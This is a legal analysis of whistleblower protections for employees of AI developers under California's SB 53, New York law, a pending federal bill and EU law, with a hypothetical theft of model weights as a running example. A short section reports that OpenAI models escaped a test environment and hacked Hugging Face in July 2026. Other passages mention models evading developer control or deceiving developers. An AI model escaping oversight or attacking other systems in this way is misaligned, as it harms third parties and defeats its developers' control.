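A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The act sets no minimum standard for either, but it makes the company's published commitments legally binding. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

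SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek in court.

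### Who can report, and about what

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 gave employees of frontier developers more violations to report, such as a false claim about a safety test or a failure to report an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this the act's major success.

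When a reported danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", which it defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may eventually settle the question, but until then some employees can't be sure whether they are covered before they report.

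Neither law protects contractors, although frontier developers often hire them to test models. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) points to the state's broad definition of "employee" and suggests that developers make sure their contractors' practices comply too.

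A covered employee's report must concern a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
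- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some serious dangers. A cyberattack that a criminal directs a model to carry out may not qualify, however much damage it does. A model likely to cause 20 separate accidents with ten deaths each would threaten 200 lives, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The act also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that the atomic tests in Nevada were also lawful but harmed people's health.

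Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs if she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. She doesn't have to prove it. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), the act mostly protects reports about harm that has already occurred. But the requirement of actual harm comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what companies must report and which employees count as covered.

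The threshold is still hard to apply. A biologist who finds that a model gives useful advice on weapons may have no good way to tell whether an attack would injure 40 people or 400. The Institute for Law & AI expects this uncertainty to deter potential whistleblowers and notes that a threshold of more than 50 casualties is unprecedented in whistleblower law.

### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The act doesn't define "federal authority", which may not include members of Congress. It also doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, even though companies send their incident reports there. Employees can report lawbreaking to that office under the general statute, but not a danger that breaks no law. The act doesn't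 explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must give the sender monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses.

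This resembles part of Saunders's proposal because it gets employees' concerns to the board. However, the act doesn't stop a company from trying to identify the sender, which would be easier if only a small group may use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet a "reasonable cause to believe" standard to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

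SB 53 lets a safety researcher warn the state about a dangerous but lawful release, though the officials who receive the warning may lack the authority to stop it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour.

### What retaliation costs the company

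Whistleblowers can sue under SB 53, but only the Attorney General can enforce the companies' other duties. The burden of proof in whistleblower suits is the same as under AIR21, the aviation law.

*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the full act, allows a judge to order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing relief would discourage other employees from reporting, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. Such an order could help an employee much sooner than the Labor Department's process for aviation workers.

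The remedies an employee can win are less clear. Luskin complains that the act doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and that it lets companies require private arbitration. The Institute for Law & AI reads the act as extending the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages, to people who report catastrophic risks.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. The maximum retaliation fine is about a week's median pay for an engineer at Anthropic, based on Ganz and Koch's figures. A large developer has more reason to fear the employee's lawsuit than the fine.

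SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. Like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, the ban applies to the agreement itself, and it covers reports of dangers even when no law has been broken.

### When stolen weights count as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, once for companies' reporting duties and once for whistleblowers. A company must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The whistleblower definition also covers thefts that result in "damage to, or loss of, property".

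SB 53 wouldn't require a developer to report the theft of a model as a critical safety incident if a foreign intelligence service copied the model and used it for a year without injuring anyone. The San Francisco Public Press reports that an earlier version of the bill required developers to report theft more broadly, but the final version limited that duty to cases of physical harm.

It is unclear whether copying the weights is itself a loss of property. Weights can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and are worth less to the developer once a competitor has them. But the developer still has the original, and the act requires the theft to *result in* damage or loss, which suggests that copying alone isn't enough. The rules on companies' duties define property as "tangible or intangible". The whistleblower chapter uses several definitions from those rules, but not this one. In both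 parts, a fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count as damage to or loss of property.

Treating the copying of model weights as a loss would have a limited effect, because the whistleblower chapter uses its definition of an incident only to determine which employees are covered. Staff who protect the weights would have a stronger claim to be covered, but the company would still have no duty to report a theft that injured nobody, and an employee who reported it would still need to show a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

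Poor security can create a catastrophic risk under the act, because the definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model. An employee could therefore report weak defences before any theft, as long as it was foreseeable that a stolen copy would contribute to a disaster above the threshold.

### Three people who know about a theft

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco discovers that an outsider has copied the weights of its best model. The theft hasn't hurt anyone so far, and the company decides to keep it secret. A safety researcher, an infrastructure engineer and a freelance tester know about the theft.

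The researcher assesses whether models could help people make biological weapons, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. If her tests give her reasonable cause to believe that the stolen model creates a catastrophic risk, she can tell the Attorney General, a federal agency such as the FBI, her manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate. She can also use the anonymous channel. If the model isn't dangerous enough to meet the threshold, she has to find a violation of the law to report.

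The engineer found the theft in the server logs. He may be a covered employee because he helps protect the weights, but he can't be sure that a court would agree. He would be safer reporting lawbreaking. Suppose the company's published framework says that it blocks large transfers of data out of its servers, and he knows that managers turned the block off months ago. He can report this violation to his manager, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services, whether or not he is a covered employee. He could also argue that section 1102.5 protects a report of the theft itself, since theft is a crime and the section, as the Institute for Law & AI describes it, covers violations of the law without specifying that the employer must have committed them.

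The tester may know as much about the model's dangers as the researcher does, but neither law protects her unless a court treats her as an employee. The developer could end her contract the day after she called the Attorney General. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but this theft doesn't qualify because it has injured nobody. The office also doesn't have to review reports from the public. If a testing firm employed her, section 1102.5 would forbid the firm to punish her for reporting lawbreaking, but it wouldn't stop the developer from ending the firm's contract.

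None of the three would have explicit protection for telling a journalist.

### Why California chose a narrow law

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in early September 2025 limited the protection to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly against companies. He also said his group took seriously the companies' concern about their trade secrets.

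The trade-secret argument against covering contractors is weak for SB 53. The law protects only reports to officials or inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Letting contractors report to the Attorney General on the same terms would add little risk that a competitor learns the company's secrets, as long as the state keeps the reports secure.

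Unfair use is a more reasonable concern, but other industries seem to manage it. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the federal laws all protect contractors as well as employees.

Other arguments for a narrow law are stronger. People who assess risks for a living are likely to make better-informed reports, and an office with little AI expertise would probably prefer a few good reports to many vague ones. Politics also limited what legislators could achieve. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have protected contractors and advisers, after 165 opponents from the industry side campaigned against it. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". If Newsom had vetoed a second broad bill, employees would have had only the general statute.

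Groups that had supported earlier drafts were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to predict how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause rather than certainty, but the choice may feel that way to an employee whose job is at stake.

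Employees outside the covered group may still be able to sue if they are dismissed. Luskin notes that California courts already allow lawsuits over dismissals that violate public policy, and that these lawsuits don't have to meet SB 53's threshold.

### New York's broader protection

New York already had a broader whistleblower law. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers people in any industry who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It protects contractors and covers dangers to a single person.

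Under this law, the freelance tester would be much more likely to be protected. She would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific, which could be difficult if nobody knew who had the weights or what they planned to do with them. She would probably also need to work in New York, since California's equivalent covers only employment under California law. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in the San Francisco area, so section 740 may not protect them.

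New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft included its own ban on retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The state decided to rely on its existing whistleblower law instead.

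The RAISE Act gives employees more violations to report. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office will oversee the companies. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review their frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. If the centre's experts can also examine employees' reports, New York will have some of the technical knowledge that the SEC lacked when it received the warnings about Madoff.

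Illinois has followed California with a similar act that also requires independent audits. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) lists Connecticut among the states that have recently passed AI laws, covering subjects such as frontier models, chatbots and automated decisions. Federal law could still override these state laws.

### New York's call for tips

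On 17 September 2026, before the RAISE Act took effect, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can send complaints through a secure, confidential portal.

The portal gives insiders a clearer place to report concerns than California's law does, but it doesn't change who is protected from retaliation or give James new powers over the companies. Mondaq lists the laws she could use in the meantime, including a state law that requires reasonable security for personal data and a federal law against computer hacking. The data security law would cover a tip about poorly protected customer records, but it might not cover one about poorly protected model weights, because weights aren't customer records.

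In November 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also provide technical expertise for investigations across her office. It was still recruiting lawyers that month, so it is too early to judge how well the unit can assess a technical warning.

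### How California has used SB 53 so far

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This may be because the act makes a loss of control over a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can be reportable even if no one is hurt, but only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

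Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information.

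*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends SB 53's general approach, which trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets the government check their claims. It argues that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while the evidence SB 53 produces could lead to better ones. But it also calls for California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The approach needs evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face hack, which the act didn't require OpenAI to report. Several people who worked on the paper have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

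California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used older laws to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit claims public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on SB 53. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

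Bonta's office also needs information from insiders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents. It has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Because the lawsuit alleges violations of general state law, section 1102.5 protects OpenAI employees who respond if they reasonably believe the company broke that law. They need not show a risk to more than 50 people, but contractors may not have the same protection.

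The public doesn't yet know how many people have used SB 53's whistleblower provisions. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about reports from covered employees. The annual report doesn't have to cover violations that other employees report under the general statute, so it may miss much of the whistleblowing that SB 53 made possible.

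## Federal law: the present gap and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In most states, whistleblower law protects private-sector staff only when they report lawbreaking. Federal law probably doesn't protect an AI researcher in those states who reports a dangerous but lawful model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would change this, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

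### What federal law leaves out

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry or offence at a time. Aviation mechanics, nuclear workers and accountants at public companies each have their own statute. AI safety staff have no equivalent, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Sunday Read* notes in arguing for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Some existing statutes could still incidentally protect an AI employee. If a developer lied to investors about a safety test, an employee could report the lie to the SEC, and Dodd-Frank would protect her. But if the developer told investors the truth about the test and released the model anyway, she would have no securities violation to report.

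The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". A government scientist who tested a model and warned that it could help people make biological weapons might be protected, while a company researcher who gave the same warning might not be.

Employees of federal contractors have similar protection under a separate statute. That law might help staff at developers that sell to the government, although a company could argue that it doesn't cover dangers unrelated to its contract. A Senate bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, was on the House's agenda for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

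Sayidali and colleagues apply current law to the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. They conclude that it is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's models would escape and had warned a government body.

### Two kinds of report that the bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, U.S. Senate, 2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. He has said AI whistleblowers had already come to him, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Senator*. The bill would protect reports about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability".

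Under the bill, an AI violation can be a breach of any federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that such a failure has occurred. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

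This wording leaves some doubt about whether early warnings are protected, because it refers to the company's response to a danger rather than the danger itself. Suppose a biologist tells her manager that a model gives useful advice on spreading a pathogen, and the company fires her the next day. The company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when she spoke up. She could reply that leaving the model running was already a failure to respond. Congress could resolve this by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York's section 740 does.

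The bill also might not protect an employee who reports that her company broke a state AI law such as SB 53, since breaking that law isn't a violation of federal law. To be protected, she would have to show that she reasonably believed the company was also mishandling a substantial and specific danger.

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be at or above the state of the art at the time. A lapse can qualify even if nothing was stolen and no one was hurt. SB 53, by contrast, requires a company to report a completed theft of its model weights only if the theft causes death or injury.

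The definition clearly covers weak protection of a leading model's weights. Whether it covers weak protection of the research ideas behind the model is less clear, because the bill defines the protected technology as a system that performs at a certain level. A two-page description of a training method is not such a system, although a thief could use it to build one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo on OpenAI's weak security covered a subject close to the bill's definition, so sending it to the company's leaders would probably have counted as a protected disclosure. Sending it to board members is a slightly harder case, because an internal recipient must be the employee's supervisor or someone "working for the employer" who can act on the problem. OpenAI said it dismissed him for sharing a different document with three outside researchers, which the bill would not have protected.

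### Who could report, and to whom

The Senate text covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any company that pays people for work and engages in commerce. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. Both OpenAI and a bank that uses machine learning to approve loans would be employers under the bill.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to deal with the problem. It would not protect reports to journalists. The bill doesn't create an office to receive reports, so an employee would have to work out which agency could understand a disputed test result.

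The Act would protect the researcher, engineer and freelance tester who learned of the hypothetical theft in San Francisco if they told the FBI about the lapse that let the thief in. The engineer would no longer have to wonder whether a court would consider him a "covered employee", and the tester would be protected as a contractor.

### How a claim would work

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would apply the same procedures and contributing-factor test as under AIR21. If the department has issued no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. Nuclear workers must wait a year for the same option. Because the department has handled some aviation cases slowly, the right to go to court after six months could matter a great deal.

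An employee without a lawyer could miss the bill's deadlines. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim. That limit applies to lawsuits, which an employee must also file within three years of when she learned, or should have learned, the important facts. But she can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and AIR21's rules give her 90 days to do that. Someone who waited a year because she had read about the six-year limit could lose her claim, much as Paul Somers did under Sarbanes-Oxley.

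An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. She could not waive these rights in a contract, and the company could not force her into private arbitration first. The bill does not include rewards for reporting or fines for the company.

### The defence-bill amendment and the House draft

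In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress treats that bill as must-pass, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the best chance of reaching a vote. This route through Congress is the amendment's main advantage over S. 1792. Sayidali and colleagues also praise the amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors when Grassley introduced it.

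Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released the Great American AI Act that same month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft covering research funding, cybersecurity, education and safety rules for the largest models. It also included whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues think all three proposals get most of the important details right, such as requiring only a reasonable belief, though they qualify this with "to an extent" for the House draft. They consider S. 1792 the strongest.

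The main difference between the House draft and S. 1792 is that the House draft would also override some state AI laws for three years. Either proposal could give an employee in California a federal claim, but the House draft might also remove the state rules whose violation she would be reporting.

### Silencing agreements without a penalty

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps that all of these proposals share. One is that a company could still ask employees to sign an agreement forbidding them to contact the government. The company would commit no offence by writing the agreement. The agreement would not defeat a whistleblower's claim, but an employee who doesn't know that may stay silent.

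The text of S. 1792 supports the criticism. Its ban on waivers protects the employee's own rights and remedies, and only someone who has suffered retaliation can bring a claim. Under Rule 21F-17, by contrast, the SEC can fine a company for the agreement alone.

An AI version of that rule would need an agency to enforce it. The SEC supervises securities markets and has lawyers who read companies' contracts, but no federal agency has a similar role for frontier AI. The Labor Department could take on enforcement.

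Congress would also do better to put the ban in the statute than to leave it to agency guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned financial companies in 2024 about overly broad nondisclosure agreements, then withdrew the warning. In May 2026 the Senate debated and rejected a motion to take up a resolution against the withdrawal (Congress.wiki, *Record*, 2026).

### Testers whom the company doesn't pay

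The bill covers only people whom a company pays. Academics and volunteers who test AI models for free also find dangerous behaviour in them. A company can suspend these researchers' accounts, and they may also face lawsuits for breaking the terms of service.

Under the bill, providing "any compensation" is enough to make someone an employer, so a tester who received a small fee would probably have protection that an unpaid tester doing the same work would not. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by giving testers free access instead of money.

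To protect unpaid testers, the bill would have to add them to the list of covered people and also name the loss of access as a form of retaliation, because it forbids discrimination in the terms of employment or contract work, which a volunteer doesn't have. Companies could reasonably object that a researcher trying to make a model write malicious code looks the same as a criminal doing so. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut someone off. Congress could begin with testers whom companies have invited, since the companies already know who they are and what they are trying to do.

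### What double back pay would leave uncovered

The bill doesn't mention equity, but it forbids a company to discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or "post-employment". A court could well decide that this covers cancelling a former employee's shares or excluding her from a share sale. She would still have to prove what she lost. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might dismiss the value of a private company's shares as speculative.

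In a hypothetical example, an engineer earns $400,000 a year and owns $2 million in vested shares that she hasn't been able to sell. Her company fires her for making a protected disclosure, and she is out of work for two years before she wins her case. She has lost $800,000 in salary, so double back pay comes to $1.6 million before interest. The table shows how she fares if the court awards her nothing for the shares.

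| What happens to her shares | Total loss | Double back pay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can sell them as before | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 million gain |
| She sells them later for 30% less | $1.4 million | $1.6 million | $0.2 million gain |
| She loses them completely | $2.8 million | $1.6 million | $1.2 million loss |

Double back pay therefore covers her losses as long as the shares fall by less than 40%. That margin shrinks if she finds other work, because courts normally deduct what an employee earned elsewhere. If she took a job at $300,000 for the second year, her lost salary would be $500,000 and double back pay would be $1 million. A 25% fall in the shares would then cancel out the extra $500,000.

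These figures assume that she wins. Suppose she loses the shares and can recover their full value only through a court award. A successful claim would bring $3.6 million against losses of $2.8 million, so she would need about a 78% chance of winning to break even on average. If the award did not cover the shares, she would lose money even if she won.

Sayidali and colleagues propose that the law name the clawback of equity as retaliation. That would settle whether a whistleblower could claim for the shares, but the court would still have to value them. Congress could address that too, for example by telling courts to use the price in the company's most recent share sale.

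### Trade secrets, leaks and weak claims

Companies have good reason to worry that whistleblowers will expose their trade secrets. S. 1792 reduces this risk by protecting only reports made to officials, to Congress or within the company, so an employee could not use it to defend giving model weights to a competitor. But the bill doesn't require any of Congress's 535 voting members to keep a report confidential. California's SB 53 at least exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

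The bill also leaves some risk for the whistleblower. It protects only a "lawful act", and the federal trade-secret immunity applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee revealed a trade secret to explain a danger that broke no law, her employer might argue that her report was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects would remove this risk.

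Reports about weak security need even more care, because a detailed description of a flaw would help an attacker exploit it. An employee can often tell an official that a company has stopped blocking large data transfers without explaining how to get past its other defences. But an investigator will eventually need the details, and an ordinary congressional office may not be a safe place to store them. The designated federal office that LawAI recommends could be built to hold such reports securely.

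The third worry is that employees will make weak claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a vague danger, then claim the dismissal was retaliation and seek double back pay. This is more likely under the bill, which covers almost every employer that uses AI, than under a law limited to frontier developers.

There are some safeguards against this, including early screening of complaints under AIR21's procedures. The test of a substantial and specific danger also excludes general unease about AI. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used the test for decades, and courts have not required employees to show that a catastrophe was coming. The remaining burden would fall mainly on the Labor Department, which would have more complaints to sort through and already takes a long time over some of them.

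### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee that handles health, education and labour. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's report did not identify an objector. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

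Other AI bills failed in the same way around that time. Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models. Paul argued that such a broad rule could affect AI throughout the economy, including in medicine (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican also blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. One senator can easily stop a bill by this route, so these objections don't show how the whole Senate would vote on whistleblower protection.

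The defence bill was also unfinished. The House passed its version in July, but the Senate's stalled over spending and the conflict with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that staff began reconciling the two in September and that a vote was unlikely before December. Its list of the major unresolved issues doesn't include AI whistleblowers. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) notes that negotiators were still at work on 28 November. By early December, Congress also had to prevent a government shutdown on the 11th, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*.

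Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. If the whistleblower amendment isn't in the final defence bill, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Half of the original sponsors of S. 1792 are Democrats, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt its chances, but the sponsors will still have to persuade a committee to consider it.

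### How federal law could weaken state protections

Congress may also override (pre-empt) state AI laws. The Trump administration has tried to limit these laws without a new statute. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, arguing that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

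A statute would have a stronger legal basis. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, the draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. It would have left in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as general consumer protection and civil rights laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

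Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state laws that apply generally. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the act covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53.

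New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would probably survive, because they protect workers in every industry. New York's decision to rely on its older law rather than the RAISE Act now looks useful. Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking, so if Congress overrode SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, employees would have fewer violations to report, unless the federal act imposed similar duties.

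SB 53's whistleblower rules are at greater risk because they apply only to AI developers. The FRONTIER Act might not pre-empt the ban on retaliation, which isn't obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incident reporting. A company would have a better argument that the Act pre-empts the duty to run an anonymous reporting channel and keep directors informed about what employees report. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers warned in June 2026 that technology companies would use the draft's pre-emption clause in court to strike down state measures. Even if California won such a case, employees would be unsure of their protection until it was decided.

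On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revised version that would avoid much of this problem. It would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. A court might still have to decide which law is more protective. For example, New York covers dangers to a single person, while California requires an anonymous channel inside the company.

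Technology companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable complaint about different reporting deadlines or definitions of an AI product. It is a weaker complaint about whistleblower protection, because a company that never retaliates against anyone complies with every state's ban on retaliation.

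Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." His own bill would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it in 2027. For now, a Utah researcher who fears that a lawful model is dangerous has no state or federal AI whistleblower law to rely on.

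## European law: reporting channels and security duties for AI developers

A researcher in Dublin with the same fear has more law to rely on. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models and to protect those models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the act against model developers, and a separate EU law has protected people who report breaches of it.

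### Who can report

The EU's Whistleblower Directive applies to reports of infringements of the AI Act, under a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. The directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law, so the details differ between countries.

The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, former staff, job applicants and anyone working for a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. The freelance tester in the Californian example, who had almost no protection there, would be protected in Dublin. If she worked for a testing firm, the developer could not lawfully punish her by cancelling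 the firm's contract.

Under the directive, retaliation includes threats and financial loss. The directive doesn't mention equity, but a former employee whose company threatened to cancel her vested shares because of a report would have a strong argument that this was retaliation. No contract can waive these rights, and member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report or tries to, though each country sets the size of the penalty. An exit agreement that forbids contact with the AI Office could therefore expose a company to a penalty, much as a similar agreement could under Rule 21F-17 in American finance.

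The directive also requires an employee to prove less than AIR21, the American aviation law, does. She must show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove it acted on "duly justified grounds". A mechanic dismissed for lateness would need no evidence that her complaint had influenced her manager. AIR21 is tougher on employers in one respect, because it requires clear and convincing evidence from them, while the directive leaves the standard of proof to national courts.

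### Dangers that break no rule

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, not danger alone. This limit matters less for AI because the AI Act makes it unlawful to neglect certain dangers. In the EU, the safety tester in LawAI's bioweapons example could argue that her company had failed in its duty to mitigate the risk. She would need only reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and within the directive's scope. The term "breach" also includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose and violations that are very likely but haven't happened yet.

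Some dangers still fall outside the reporting rules because they involve no breach. If a developer has assessed a risk, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable, a researcher who considers that judgement reckless may only be reporting a disagreement.

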